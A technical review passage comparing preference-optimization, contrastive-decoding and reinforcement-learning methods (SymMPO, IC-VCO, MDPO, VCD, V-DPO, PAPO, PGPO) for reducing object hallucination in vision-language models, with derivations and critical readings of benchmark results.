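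The paired loss is closer to the image-contrast loss than the theoretical dispute suggests. An image contrast in both directions uses the same four rewards as the paired loss, with the same signs, but groups them by response instead of by image, as the rearrangement for the dog and cat responses showed. All the weights are one half at the start of training, so both losses give the same first update. The terms missing from the two image contrasts are $c$ and $-c$, which cancel when the comparisons are added, but not inside each sigmoid.

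Differences appear later because different influences cancel out in the two losses. A response pair cancels anything that changes both responses to an image equally, including $Z$, while an image pair cancels anything that changes a response equally under both images, such as a habit learned from the text. Response pairs alone therefore allow the text shortcut that Zhang and colleagues describe. SymMPO reduces this risk by reversing the preferred response for the second image, so a habit of favoring dog responses helps in one comparison and hurts in the other.

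SymMPO also has a margin term, which keeps the preference gaps for the two images similar. With $\ell$ for a log ratio, or $\hat r/\beta$, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \Big(\big[\ell(m,x,y) - \ell(m,x,y')\big] - \big[\ell(m',x,y') - \ell(m',x,y)\big]\Big)^2$$

Liu and colleagues justify it by saying that nearly identical images should produce similar gaps. That isn't obviously true, because the reference model might already handle one image well and need a larger change for the other. Rearranging the term gives a better justification:

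$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \Big(\big[\ell(m,x,y) + \ell(m',x,y)\big] - \big[\ell(m,x,y') + \ell(m',x,y')\big]\Big)^2$$

The term is thus zero when training has raised both responses by the same total amount across the two images. It penalizes a model for favoring one response regardless of the image, a reliance on text that the image contrast is meant to prevent.

The full objective adds ordinary DPO on the original image, with a separate incorrect response $y^-$, and anchor terms for both correct responses:

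$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SymMPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{response}}(m,x,y,y^-) + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}(m,x,y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}(m',x,y')$$

To build the responses, Liu and colleagues have Qwen2.5-VL-32B write a detailed caption for each image. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then compares several of the reference model's answers with the caption and extracts the claims that agree or conflict with it. A language model writes the correct response from the claims that agree and the incorrect one from the claims that conflict. The second image, usually a nearest neighbour from the dataset, gets a correct response in the same way.

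The paired loss works as intended only if each response fits its own image better than the other image. In one published example, the prompt asks how the people at a dinner table know each other. One response calls them a family, and the other says they are likely related or close friends. Either response would fit either image, so the useful contrast comes from incidental details such as the number of people and the colour of the chairs.

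Cancelling $Z$ makes SymMPO consistent with the derivation of DPO. But DPO doesn't always find the model that best balances reward against distance from the reference model, so a loss that matches DPO exactly can also fail to find it. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) constructs a case in which moving the probabilities away from that model's lowers the DPO loss further, because the margin between the two responses keeps growing.

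### IC-VCO's two images in one context

IC-VCO puts both images into one prompt. Let $M$ be the pair of images in random order. An added instruction, such as "respond based on the first image", tells the model which image to use. Write $x_1$ for the prompt that points to $m$ and $x_2$ for the one that points to $m'$. For $x_1$, the probability that the model prefers the correct response is

$$p_{\text{multi}} = \sigma\big(\hat r(M,x_1,y) - \hat r(M,x_1,y')\big)$$

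The loss is $-\log p_{\text{multi}}$. Both responses share the same images and instruction, so $Z(M,x_1)$ cancels. A mirrored example uses $x_2$ and prefers $y'$.

This creates a mismatch with ordinary use, where a model usually receives one image. IC-VCO therefore also trains on each image alone, with the ordinary DPO probability

$$p_{\text{single}} = \sigma\big(\hat r(m,x,y) - \hat r(m,x,y')\big)$$

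A distillation step connects the two. Distillation trains one predictor (the student) to match the output of another (the teacher). Here the two-image comparison is the teacher and the single-image comparison is the student, although both use the same model. With $q$ for the teacher's probability $p_{\text{multi}}$, held constant so that this step can't change the teacher, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = -\big[q\log p_{\text{single}} + (1-q)\log(1-p_{\text{single}})\big]$$

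It applies only when $q$ is above 0.5, so that the teacher has ranked the pair correctly, and when $p_{\text{single}}$ is below $q$, so that the student never becomes less confident. The objective for one image is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[0.75\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{multi anchor}}) + 1.75\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{single anchor}}) + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}\Big]$$

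and training adds the same objective for the other image.

Suppose the teacher gives the correct preference a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.6. Distillation then pushes the student's margin up with a weight of $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$, which falls to zero once the student reaches 0.8. The single-image DPO loss pushes the same margin up with a weight of $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. Multiplying by the coefficients, 0.3 for distillation and 1.75 for DPO, gives weights of 0.06 and 0.70, so distillation adds less than a tenth to the push from DPO.

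The ablations fit this estimate. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave with edited images, removing distillation lowered IC-VCO's average over five benchmarks from 63.35 to 63.04, and removing the single-image branch lowered it to 62.69. Removing both conditions on distillation gave 63.22, and letting distillation change the teacher gave 63.12. These differences are small, and Deng and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

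Deng and colleagues found that the teacher ranked more training pairs correctly than the student, but the teacher's accuracy was 8.4 points higher when the target image came second. The student's accuracy differed by only 0.6 points, so little of this order bias seems to have carried over to single-image answers.

MIA-DPO also puts several images in one prompt, but the extra ones are distractors. Deng and colleagues had a multimodal model check 100 of MIA-DPO's examples and found that only 21 worked in both directions, as IC-VCO requires. IC-VCO therefore needs specially matched images and a model that accepts several images at once.

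### SymMPO against MDPO

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with MDPO and SymMPO under the same settings, with the same 21,400 images and prompts:

| Measure | MDPO, 7B | SymMPO, 7B | MDPO, 13B | SymMPO, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench accuracy | 42.78% | 44.28% | 39.85% | 44.55% |
| Response-level rate, Object HalBench | 19.9% | 19.5% | 20.9% | 20.4% |
| MMHal-Bench rating | 2.71 | 2.89 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
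| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 50.0% | 42.7% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| AMBER accuracy | 80.6% | 82.6% | 83.8% | 84.9% |

SymMPO did better on all 20 scores that Liu and colleagues report for the two models, including the ones not shown here. But the scores overlap in what they measure, and some differences are tiny. On Object HalBench, SymMPO leads by only one or two of 300 descriptions. On MMHal-Bench, it leads by seven questions for the smaller model and four for the larger one. The AMBER results are stronger evidence because they come from about 14,200 questions.

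The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the partition function, because SymMPO also trains on a correct response to the second image, which MDPO doesn't use. When Liu and colleagues removed the paired loss, the smaller model's accuracy on AMBER was 81.7%, still 1.1 points above MDPO's. More than half of SymMPO's lead in accuracy therefore remained without the paired loss, and the anchor on the second image's response may explain some of it. But on MMHal-Bench, SymMPO without the paired loss had the same hallucination rate as MDPO.

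SymMPO's advantage disappears in Deng and colleagues' experiments. The table gives each method's lead over MDPO in the average score across their five benchmarks. The last column recalculates IC-VCO's lead without BLINK, a visual perception benchmark.

| Model and second images | SymMPO's lead over MDPO | IC-VCO's lead over MDPO | IC-VCO's lead without BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, synthetic | −0.14 | 1.19 | 0.48 |
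| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | 0.09 | 1.33 | 0.72 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, edited | −0.11 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

SymMPO scored higher than MDPO twice and lower twice, and the average difference is less than 0.01 points. If leaving out $c$ seriously damaged training, SymMPO should have done better.

SymMPO was at a disadvantage, though, because Deng and colleagues removed its separate DPO term, which needs an extra incorrect response for each image. MDPO was trained here on the correct responses to both images. If each example used the other image's response as the rejected one, as seems likely from the data, MDPO made the same two response comparisons as SymMPO's paired loss. The methods would then have differed mainly in that MDPO added image contrasts and SymMPO added the small margin term. In that case, the near-tie suggests that the image contrasts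 had little effect.

### IC-VCO's lead and the mismatch test

IC-VCO did best in all four settings, but much of its lead comes from BLINK, where it beat MDPO by 1.0 to 4.1 points. Several of BLINK's tasks require a model to compare images, and IC-VCO trains on prompts with two images. Unlike the other methods, it also used two-image examples in the fine-tuning before preference training.

On questions about whether an object exists, IC-VCO scored higher than MDPO in all eight comparisons on AMBER and CRPE, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. On AMBER's relation questions, it scored lower in all four comparisons, by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The gains on existence questions may matter for object hallucination, but cancelling $Z$ may not have produced them, since SymMPO also cancels $Z$ and did no better than MDPO overall.

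Deng and colleagues ran a separate test of the mismatch between partition functions. With one image per prompt, they compared ordinary DPO with a version that used image contrasts instead. The image contrasts lowered the overall score by 1.97 points on synthetic images and 0.56 points on edited ones. With two images per prompt, they kept the images the same but compared each response under the two instructions:

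$$\hat r(M,x_1,y) > \hat r(M,x_2,y), \qquad \hat r(M,x_2,y') > \hat r(M,x_1,y')$$

$Z(M,x_1)$ and $Z(M,x_2)$ differ, so this brings back the mismatch. Performance fell here too, but by less.

The test shows that response comparisons work better than image comparisons when a developer can use only one. It doesn't show that the missing $Z$ is the reason, because the change also removes every direct comparison between a correct and an incorrect response to the same image, so the wrong response can stay too likely. The smaller loss with edited images doesn't identify the cause either, because similar images probably have similar partition functions but also offer fewer cues, such as a synthetic style. The test also differs from MDPO, which keeps DPO's response comparison and adds an image comparison to it.

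A more direct test would keep the image-contrast loss and add a random offset to $u$ for each pair. If offsets as large as 2 barely changed the results, leaving out a real $c$ of that size would probably matter little. Estimating the real $c$ would be harder, even with a reward model to score responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose reward is higher by 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight in $Z$, so a few rare responses could dominate the estimate.

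## The same comparison in decoding and reinforcement learning

The dispute over partition functions is about what an image comparison means as a reward, but researchers also compare images without treating the result as a reward difference. Some use the comparison during decoding to choose the next word, which requires no training, and others add it to reinforcement learning.

### The image gap as mutual information

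The quantity they share is the image gap, here for a single token $w$ at position $t$:

$$S_t(w) = \log \pi(w \mid m,x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi(w \mid m',x,y_{<t})$$

If the second condition has no image at all, the gap resembles pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(w;m \mid x) = \log\frac{p(w,m \mid x)}{p(w \mid x)\,p(m \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(w \mid m,x)}{p(w \mid x)}$$

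For example, if "sink" has a probability of 0.60 with the kitchen photograph and 0.15 without it, the PMI is $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

The match is exact only if $p(w \mid x)$ is the average over all the images that might accompany the prompt. A model that receives no image doesn't compute that average, and it may behave oddly because such inputs were rare in its training. With a manipulated image $m'$ instead, $p(w \mid x)$ cancels, and the gap is the difference between the word's PMI with $m$ and its PMI with $m'$.

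The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions is the average gap over the words the model might choose, weighted by their probability given the original image. Unlike the gap for a single word, the divergence can't be negative, and it doesn't show which words gained probability.

### Choosing words by their image gap

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, proposed running the model twice at each position, once with the original image and once with a noisy copy. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) then combines the two sets of logits $z$, the scores that a model turns into probabilities:

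$$z_{\text{VCD}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,z(w \mid m) - \alpha\,z(w \mid m')$$

This adds $\alpha$ times the image gap to the word's ordinary log-probability, so that

$$p_{\text{VCD}}(w) \propto \pi(w \mid m)\left(\frac{\pi(w \mid m)}{\pi(w \mid m')}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the next word in the kitchen description can only be "cupboard", which is correct, or "toaster", which is false. With $\alpha = 1$, the calculation is:

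| | "cupboard" | "toaster" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, original image | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probability, noisy image | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Original squared, divided by noisy | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability after VCD | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The noise made "toaster" more likely, so VCD lowers the word's probability. But if the model had mistaken a bread bin for a toaster, noise could hide the misleading shape and reduce the probability of "toaster" to 0.30. VCD would then raise it from 0.60, its value with the original image, to 0.84. The method therefore relies on the assumption that noise makes false words more likely.

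Subtracting logits can also promote a nonsensical word if it is very unlikely given the noisy image. To prevent this, VCD applies a plausibility constraint, which removes any word whose probability given the original image is less than a tenth of the most likely word's.

In results from 2023, VCD improved F1 on POPE's yes/no questions about objects by up to 7.4 points across three models, and GPT-4V rated the models' longer answers as more accurate. Both comparisons were with ordinary sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability.

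Other decoding methods change the second input. M3ID removes the image, and HALC compares different fields of view, as *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) explains. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) introduced M3ID after finding that a model relies less on the image as its answer grows longer, and that this decline is associated with more hallucination. In captions from a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, M3ID reduced the percentage of hallucinated objects by 25%, or by 28% when combined with DPO. *VGS-Decoding* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical images, multiplying word probabilities by a factor based on the difference between the two conditions.

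### Better grounding or more "yes" answers

Accuracy on POPE can rise even if a model claims more absent objects, because half of the correct answers are "yes" and LLaVA-1.5 tends to answer "no" too often on COCO images. Leng and colleagues reported precision and recall for the 7-billion-parameter version, which is enough to calculate how often it answered "yes" about present objects and about absent ones. In the adversarial questions, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those in the picture.

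| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" about present objects | "Yes" about absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Sampling | 83.3% | 72.8% | 6.2% |
| Random | VCD | 87.7% | 83.3% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial | Sampling | 79.0% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| Adversarial | VCD | 80.9% | 83.3% | 21.5% |

On the adversarial questions, VCD made LLaVA-1.5 claim that absent objects were present almost 50% more often, even though VCD was meant to reduce this error. But for InstructBLIP, another open model, the rate of this error fell from about 27% to 20%.

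*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) explains why VCD makes LLaVA-1.5 answer "yes" more often. With the noisy image, the model mostly answers "no", so subtracting those logits favors "yes". This helps only where the model started with too few "yes" answers. The tests used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word. On COCO's random questions, VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions from GQA, another image collection, where the share was already 54.0%, VCD raised it to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

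They also tried crude ways of getting more "yes" answers. One was to change the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. This gave 89.6% on the random COCO questions, better than VCD, although it does not improve the model's use of the image.

The plausibility constraint explains much of the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. The constraint removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so sampling can no longer produce the wrong answer. On the three sets of GQA questions, adding only the constraint to sampling improved LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 1.6, 1.3 and 1.2 points, compared with 2.8, 1.4 and 1.3 points for full VCD.

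*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined individual answers from the same model. On 9,000 COCO questions, the model gave 257 wrong "yes" answers and 3,453 correct ones. VCD pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes". The average push was 3.32 log units for wrong answers and 3.60 for correct ones, and its size barely distinguished the two groups (0.523, where 0.5 is chance).

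Bendre and colleagues added one constant to the "yes" score for every question, which raised accuracy from 85.5% with greedy decoding to 86.9%, higher than VCD and two related methods. They picked the constant by its score on the same questions, so the comparison with the other methods isn't fair, but it shows how much changing the balance of "yes" and "no" answers can raise accuracy.

They also tested descriptions. The table gives response-level CHAIR on 500 COCO images for three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

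| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The constraint did better without the contrast, and greedy decoding did best on every model. Yin and colleagues also found more hallucination with VCD (25.4%) than with greedy decoding (21.6%).

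The image gap is still informative, though. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports that the model gives objects in the picture more probability than hallucinated ones when it has the image, and less when the image is removed. This is consistent with VCD's failure if noise leaves too much of the picture intact. Bendre and colleagues found that, with a noisy image, the model's internal state still carried much of the information about whether an object was present, so subtraction cancelled part of that information. A real difference between averages can also be too small to correct individual words.

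These results don't apply directly to the image-contrast loss. VCD promotes any word with a large gap, true or false, whereas the loss widens the gap for responses already marked as correct. But training can also shift the balance of "yes" and "no" answers, so a POPE or AMBER score for a trained model is much easier to interpret alongside the model's rate of "yes" answers.

### Adding the no-image comparison to DPO

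Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *V-DPO*, changed the goal from which DPO starts. Besides a high reward and a small divergence from the reference model, they ask for a large divergence between the model's answers with and without the image:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid m,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid m,x)\big) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid m,x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

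Solving this as in DPO, with the no-image distribution held fixed, gives an implicit reward with one extra term:

$$\hat r_V(m,x,y) = \hat r(m,x,y) - \lambda\,\ell(m;y), \qquad \ell(m;y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

V-DPO applies the usual $-\log\sigma$ loss to the difference between two such rewards. Because of the minus sign in the reward, a response with a large image gap has to gain more probability to reach the same reward.

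In practice, Xie and colleagues block the gradient through $\ell$, so the extra term only changes how much weight each pair gets in training and never directly widens the gap. Suppose $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1 and the image favors the correct response over the rejected one by 4 log units. The initial weight is then $\sigma(0.4) = 0.60$ instead of 0.50. If the image favors the rejected response by 4, the weight is 0.40. Training therefore starts with less weight on the pairs where the model misreads the image, which seems the opposite of what a method meant to reduce hallucination should do.

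Setting $\lambda$ equal to $\beta$, as they recommend for human-corrected data, also makes the trained model's probability given the image cancel out of $\hat r_V$, so the weight falls only if the no-image probabilities change. For their synthetic data, they recommend $\lambda = \beta/4$.

That synthetic set contains 5,000 pairs, some with two responses and some with two images. ChatGPT proposed replacing an ordinary object in a picture with an unexpected one, and an inpainting model made the edit. A filter kept an edit only if CLIP matched it to its own description better than to similar ones. Xie and colleagues compared this set with 5,000 of the human corrections from RLHF-V, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5:

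| Data | Training | POPE F1 | AMBER responses with a false object | AMBER Cover | HallusionBench question-pair accuracy | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 86.0 | 36.4% | 51.0% | 13.2% | 62% |
| Synthetic | DPO | 86.4 | 33.6% | 50.2% | 22.0% | 59% |
| Synthetic | V-DPO | 86.9 | 30.8% | 49.1% | 22.2% | 53% |
| RLHF-V | DPO | 87.1 | 27.3% | 49.7% | 16.7% | 60% |
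| RLHF-V | V-DPO | 87.2 | 27.3% | 49.7% | 17.4% | 56% |

On most of these measures, the choice of data mattered more than the extra term. Training on human corrections was better at keeping false objects out of descriptions, while training on the synthetic pairs was much better on HallusionBench, where the correct answer often changes with the image. DPO achieved nearly all of that gain without the extra term. For the image pairs, "DPO" means the image-contrast loss, so the gain may come from comparing images, although the unusual pictures could also explain it.

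V-DPO's own contribution was clearest with synthetic data, where it removed false objects from another 28 of AMBER's 1,004 descriptions but slightly reduced coverage. With human corrections, it made no difference to those descriptions. In the later comparison by Deng and colleagues, V-DPO scored within a quarter of a point of DPO in all four settings.

On POPE, the share of "yes" answers also shifted, from 54.2% before training to 44.2% after DPO on synthetic data and 47.4% after V-DPO. V-DPO's more even balance of answers may explain some of its small lead in F1.

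### Rewarding sensitivity to the image in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on questions whose final answers a program can check. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of responses to each question. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token of an above-average response more likely and every token of a below-average one less likely.

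The reward covers only the final answer, so it gives no direct credit for reading the picture correctly. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to perception, such as attaching a label to the wrong side of a triangle. Their method, PAPO, adds a term that training tries to make as large as possible:

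$$+\;\eta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m',x)\big)$$

The manipulated image $m'$ is the original with 60% of its patches masked at random.

This term differs from the image-contrast loss in two ways. First, it applies to every response the model writes, including wrong ones. Second, the model can increase it by making a response *more* likely with the masked image. This is because PAPO estimates the divergence as $\rho - \log\rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the response's probabilities under the two images. The estimate is zero when $\rho = 1$ and positive on either side (0.31 for $\rho = 2$ and 0.19 for $\rho = 0.5$). The term therefore rewards sensitivity to the image, and only the answer check favors using the image correctly.

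Second, the pressure to separate the two distributions doesn't weaken as they move apart. The divergence has no upper limit, because the probability of a response given the masked image can fall towards zero. The model can therefore keep increasing the divergence without getting any better at the task.

This happened in some of the experiments. With $\eta = 0.04$, the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for plain GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at an $\eta$ of only 0.02. A collapsed model inserted unrelated words into its reasoning. Masking the whole image rather than part of it made collapse come sooner and improved accuracy less. On the benchmarks that depend most on the image, the relative gain over GRPO was 2.3% with the whole image masked and 4.5% with 60% masked.

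Wang and colleagues noticed that as a model collapsed, its entropy rose under both images, meaning that its probability spread over more and more words. They therefore penalised entropy under both. For the larger model at 0.02, this prevented collapse and gave the best average accuracy, 61.7%. A stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model also prevented collapse, with an average accuracy of 60.4%. Penalising entropy only under the masked image delayed collapse but did not prevent it. At 0.04, the model collapsed even with entropy penalised under both images.

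The table gives average accuracy on nine sets of questions in mathematics, logic, counting and other subjects. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Model | Starting method | Alone | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% |

The largest gain is misleading because DAPO collapsed on the 7-billion-parameter model. A later comparison on a similar set of benchmarks used DAPO's best checkpoint before the collapse, and PAPO led by only 0.9 points. About 60% of the larger model's gain over GRPO comes from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Counting requires the model to see which objects are present, so this may be the result most relevant to object hallucination.

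### Giving more credit to tokens that depend on the image

PAPO treats all tokens alike, although most words in a chain of reasoning don't depend on the picture. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, who made that later comparison, use the divergence to decide which tokens training should change most. Their method, PGPO, works in four steps:

1. At each position, it measures the KL divergence between the model's next-word distributions with and without the image.
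2. It compresses these values with a logarithm and rescales them so that the least dependent token in the response scores 0 and the most dependent scores 1.
3. It gives tokens below 0.4 a weight less than 1 and raises the weight of tokens above 0.4 to as much as 3.
4. It rescales the weights so that they average 1, then multiplies each token's advantage by its weight.

Four tokens with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 would first receive weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 3, which rescaling would change to 0, 0.44, 0.89 and 2.67. PGPO does not train the model to increase the divergence itself, so unlike PAPO, it does not reward separating the two distributions without limit. In the reported runs, it trained stably without an entropy penalty.

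| Training | Average accuracy, 3B | Average accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| DAPO | 43.8% | 52.7% |
| PAPO | 45.2% | 53.6% |
| PGPO | 46.0% | 54.7% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.7% is relative to the untrained models, and DAPO achieves most of that gain too. PGPO scores about two points higher than DAPO but takes roughly 10% more training time.

*Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, which scores each token without using a second image. The score combines how similar the token's internal vectors are to those of the image with the model's uncertainty at that position. Tokens with high similarity also changed more internally when the researchers removed the image, so the score seems to capture something close to the image gap. On benchmarks of geometry, mathematics and logic,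 PEPO beat GRPO by 3.7 points with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, but beat DAPO by only 0.5.

None of these three reinforcement learning studies shows that training reduced object hallucination. The main PAPO experiments measure answer accuracy and include a hand count in which perception errors fell by 30.5%. PGPO's benchmarks cover reasoning and general visual questions, while PEPO's cover reasoning, locating objects and classifying images. The studies of VCD, M3ID and V-DPO, by contrast, measured hallucination directly.

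Ye and colleagues used CHAIR only to compare words in captions from a 3-billion-parameter model. Words for real objects depended more on the image than words for hallucinated ones did. This supports using the divergence as a warning sign of hallucination, but also suggests a weakness in PGPO. If a false "toaster" comes from the language prior and leads to a wrong answer, its low dependence on the image gives it a small weight, so training may do little to discourage it. Running CHAIR and AMBER on the same model before and after PGPO would show whether this matters.

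## When object hallucination falls and when it does not

Several teams have trained two versions of a model on the same data, one with DPO alone and one with an image-contrast loss added, and got conflicting results on hallucination. On Object HalBench, adding the loss lowered the share of descriptions with a false object by 17 points in one experiment and raised it by 7 in another. The effect seems to depend largely on how well DPO worked alone.

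### Large reductions in the MDPO experiments

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 10,000 Silkie pairs, using the same settings for DPO and MDPO. MDPO adds both the image contrast and the anchor, so the differences below reflect their combined effect.

| Model and training | Response-level rate, Object HalBench | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER responses with a false object | AMBER Cover | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
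|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, none | 43.0% | 9.8% | 64.9% | 75.6% | 58% |
| Bunny, DPO | 44.3% | 7.9% | 58.9% | 74.1% | 56% |
| Bunny, MDPO | 27.0% | 4.9% | 37.7% | 67.4% | 42% |
| LLaVA-1.5, none | 54.7% | 7.4% | 34.7% | 51.8% | 57% |
| LLaVA-1.5, DPO | 49.0% | 6.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 65% |
| LLaVA-1.5, MDPO | 35.7% | 4.4% | 24.5% | 52.4% | 54% |

On AMBER, MDPO produced about 213 fewer descriptions with false objects than DPO for Bunny and 100 fewer for LLaVA-1.5, out of 1,004. These differences are far too large to be sampling error. On MMHal-Bench, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate was 11 points lower with MDPO than with DPO, partly because DPO had made the model worse. MDPO produced only about three fewer answers with hallucinations than the original model.

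Coverage also fell, so some of the improvement may come from describing less. Combining CHAIR and Cover gives a rough estimate of how much. Bunny's descriptions included about 74 of every 100 labelled objects after DPO, plus 6.4 false ones. After MDPO, they included 67, plus 3.5 false ones. Shortening the descriptions with the same mix of true and false objects would have reduced false mentions by 9%, but they fell by 45%. For LLaVA-1.5, coverage fell by 5% and false mentions by 37%.

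This calculation is generous to MDPO, because errors tend to come late in a description and a shorter one loses them first. But brevity would explain the whole effect only if about 30% of the mentions that Bunny dropped were false, and 34% of those that LLaVA-1.5 dropped. These rates are roughly four or five times the rate in the DPO models' descriptions as a whole. A model could reach them by leaving out its lowest-confidence objects, which would be useful but isn't the same as recognizing objects more accurately. Shortening the DPO models' descriptions until their coverage matched MDPO's would show how much a simple length limit achieves.

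MDPO training cut LLaVA-1.5's share of faulty descriptions by 10 points while slightly raising its coverage, from 51.8% to 52.4%, so the improvement can't be explained by the model saying less.

Wang and colleagues also had domain experts compare answers to the MMHal-Bench questions from Bunny trained with MDPO and with DPO. The experts judged the MDPO answer at least as good on 89% of the questions. That figure includes ties, so it isn't a win rate, but it shows that the gain doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4's judgment.

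The largest improvement was on questions with a false premise. Bunny's average rating on these was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after MDPO. This category had only 12 questions but accounted for half of MDPO's overall lead over DPO. In the other seven categories, the lead averaged 0.39.

Rejecting the premise is the right response to every question in this category, so a model could score higher by disputing premises more often, without using the image any better. Ratings on the attribute questions fell from 3.92 to 3.25 with DPO and 3.08 with MDPO. This might be a small sign of that problem, but 12 questions are too few to tell. Asking the same questions about pictures in which the premise is true would show whether the model uses the image better or only disputes premises more often.

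Wang and colleagues found that MDPO's results on MMHal-Bench improved with more training pairs while DPO's did not. They also note that Bunny, trained with MDPO on 10,000 pairs, scored almost as high as Qwen-VL trained with DPO on 80,000 (2.96 against 3.01). But Qwen-VL already scored 2.89 before that training, so the similar scores are poor evidence of how the two losses compare.

### A retraining in which plain DPO did better

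Liu and colleagues retrained both methods for their SymMPO paper and got the opposite result on Object HalBench. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on 21,400 pairs of responses that a language model had rewritten from LLaVA-1.5's own correct and incorrect claims.

| Model and training | Response-level rate, Object HalBench | Object-level rate | AMBER accuracy | AMBER F1 | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
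| 7B, none | 56.5% | 27.9% | 71.8% | 74.5 | 56.2% |
| 7B, DPO | 12.9% | 8.8% | 71.3% | 82.6 | 49.0% |
| 7B, MDPO | 19.9% | 10.1% | 80.6% | 86.3 | 50.0% |
| 13B, none | 51.2% | 25.1% | 71.3% | 73.2 | 59.4% |
| 13B, DPO | 15.4% | 8.5% | 69.2% | 84.6 | 45.8% |
| 13B, MDPO | 20.9% | 10.8% | 83.8% | 88.8 | 43.8% |

The smaller model produced about 21 more faulty descriptions with MDPO than with DPO, and the larger model produced 16 more. Either difference could be partly due to chance, but both favor DPO. But on AMBER's yes/no questions, MDPO was more accurate than DPO, by 9.3 points for the smaller model and 14.6 for the larger one.

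Liu and colleagues suggest that their training data suit the yes/no questions better than they suit Object HalBench. They checked each claim against captions that cover the objects and the general scene better than the fine details, so the preference pairs contain errors about details. These errors should matter most when a model has to write a long description.

This explanation has two problems. Object HalBench checks only for COCO objects, which the captions should cover well. DPO used the same pairs, so errors in those pairs should have hurt it too.

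A modified version could still work. At the start of training, MDPO pushes up the likelihood of the correct response three times as strongly as DPO does. If some "correct" responses mention absent objects, MDPO would reinforce those mistakes more strongly than DPO would. People could test this by counting the absent objects mentioned in a sample of these responses.

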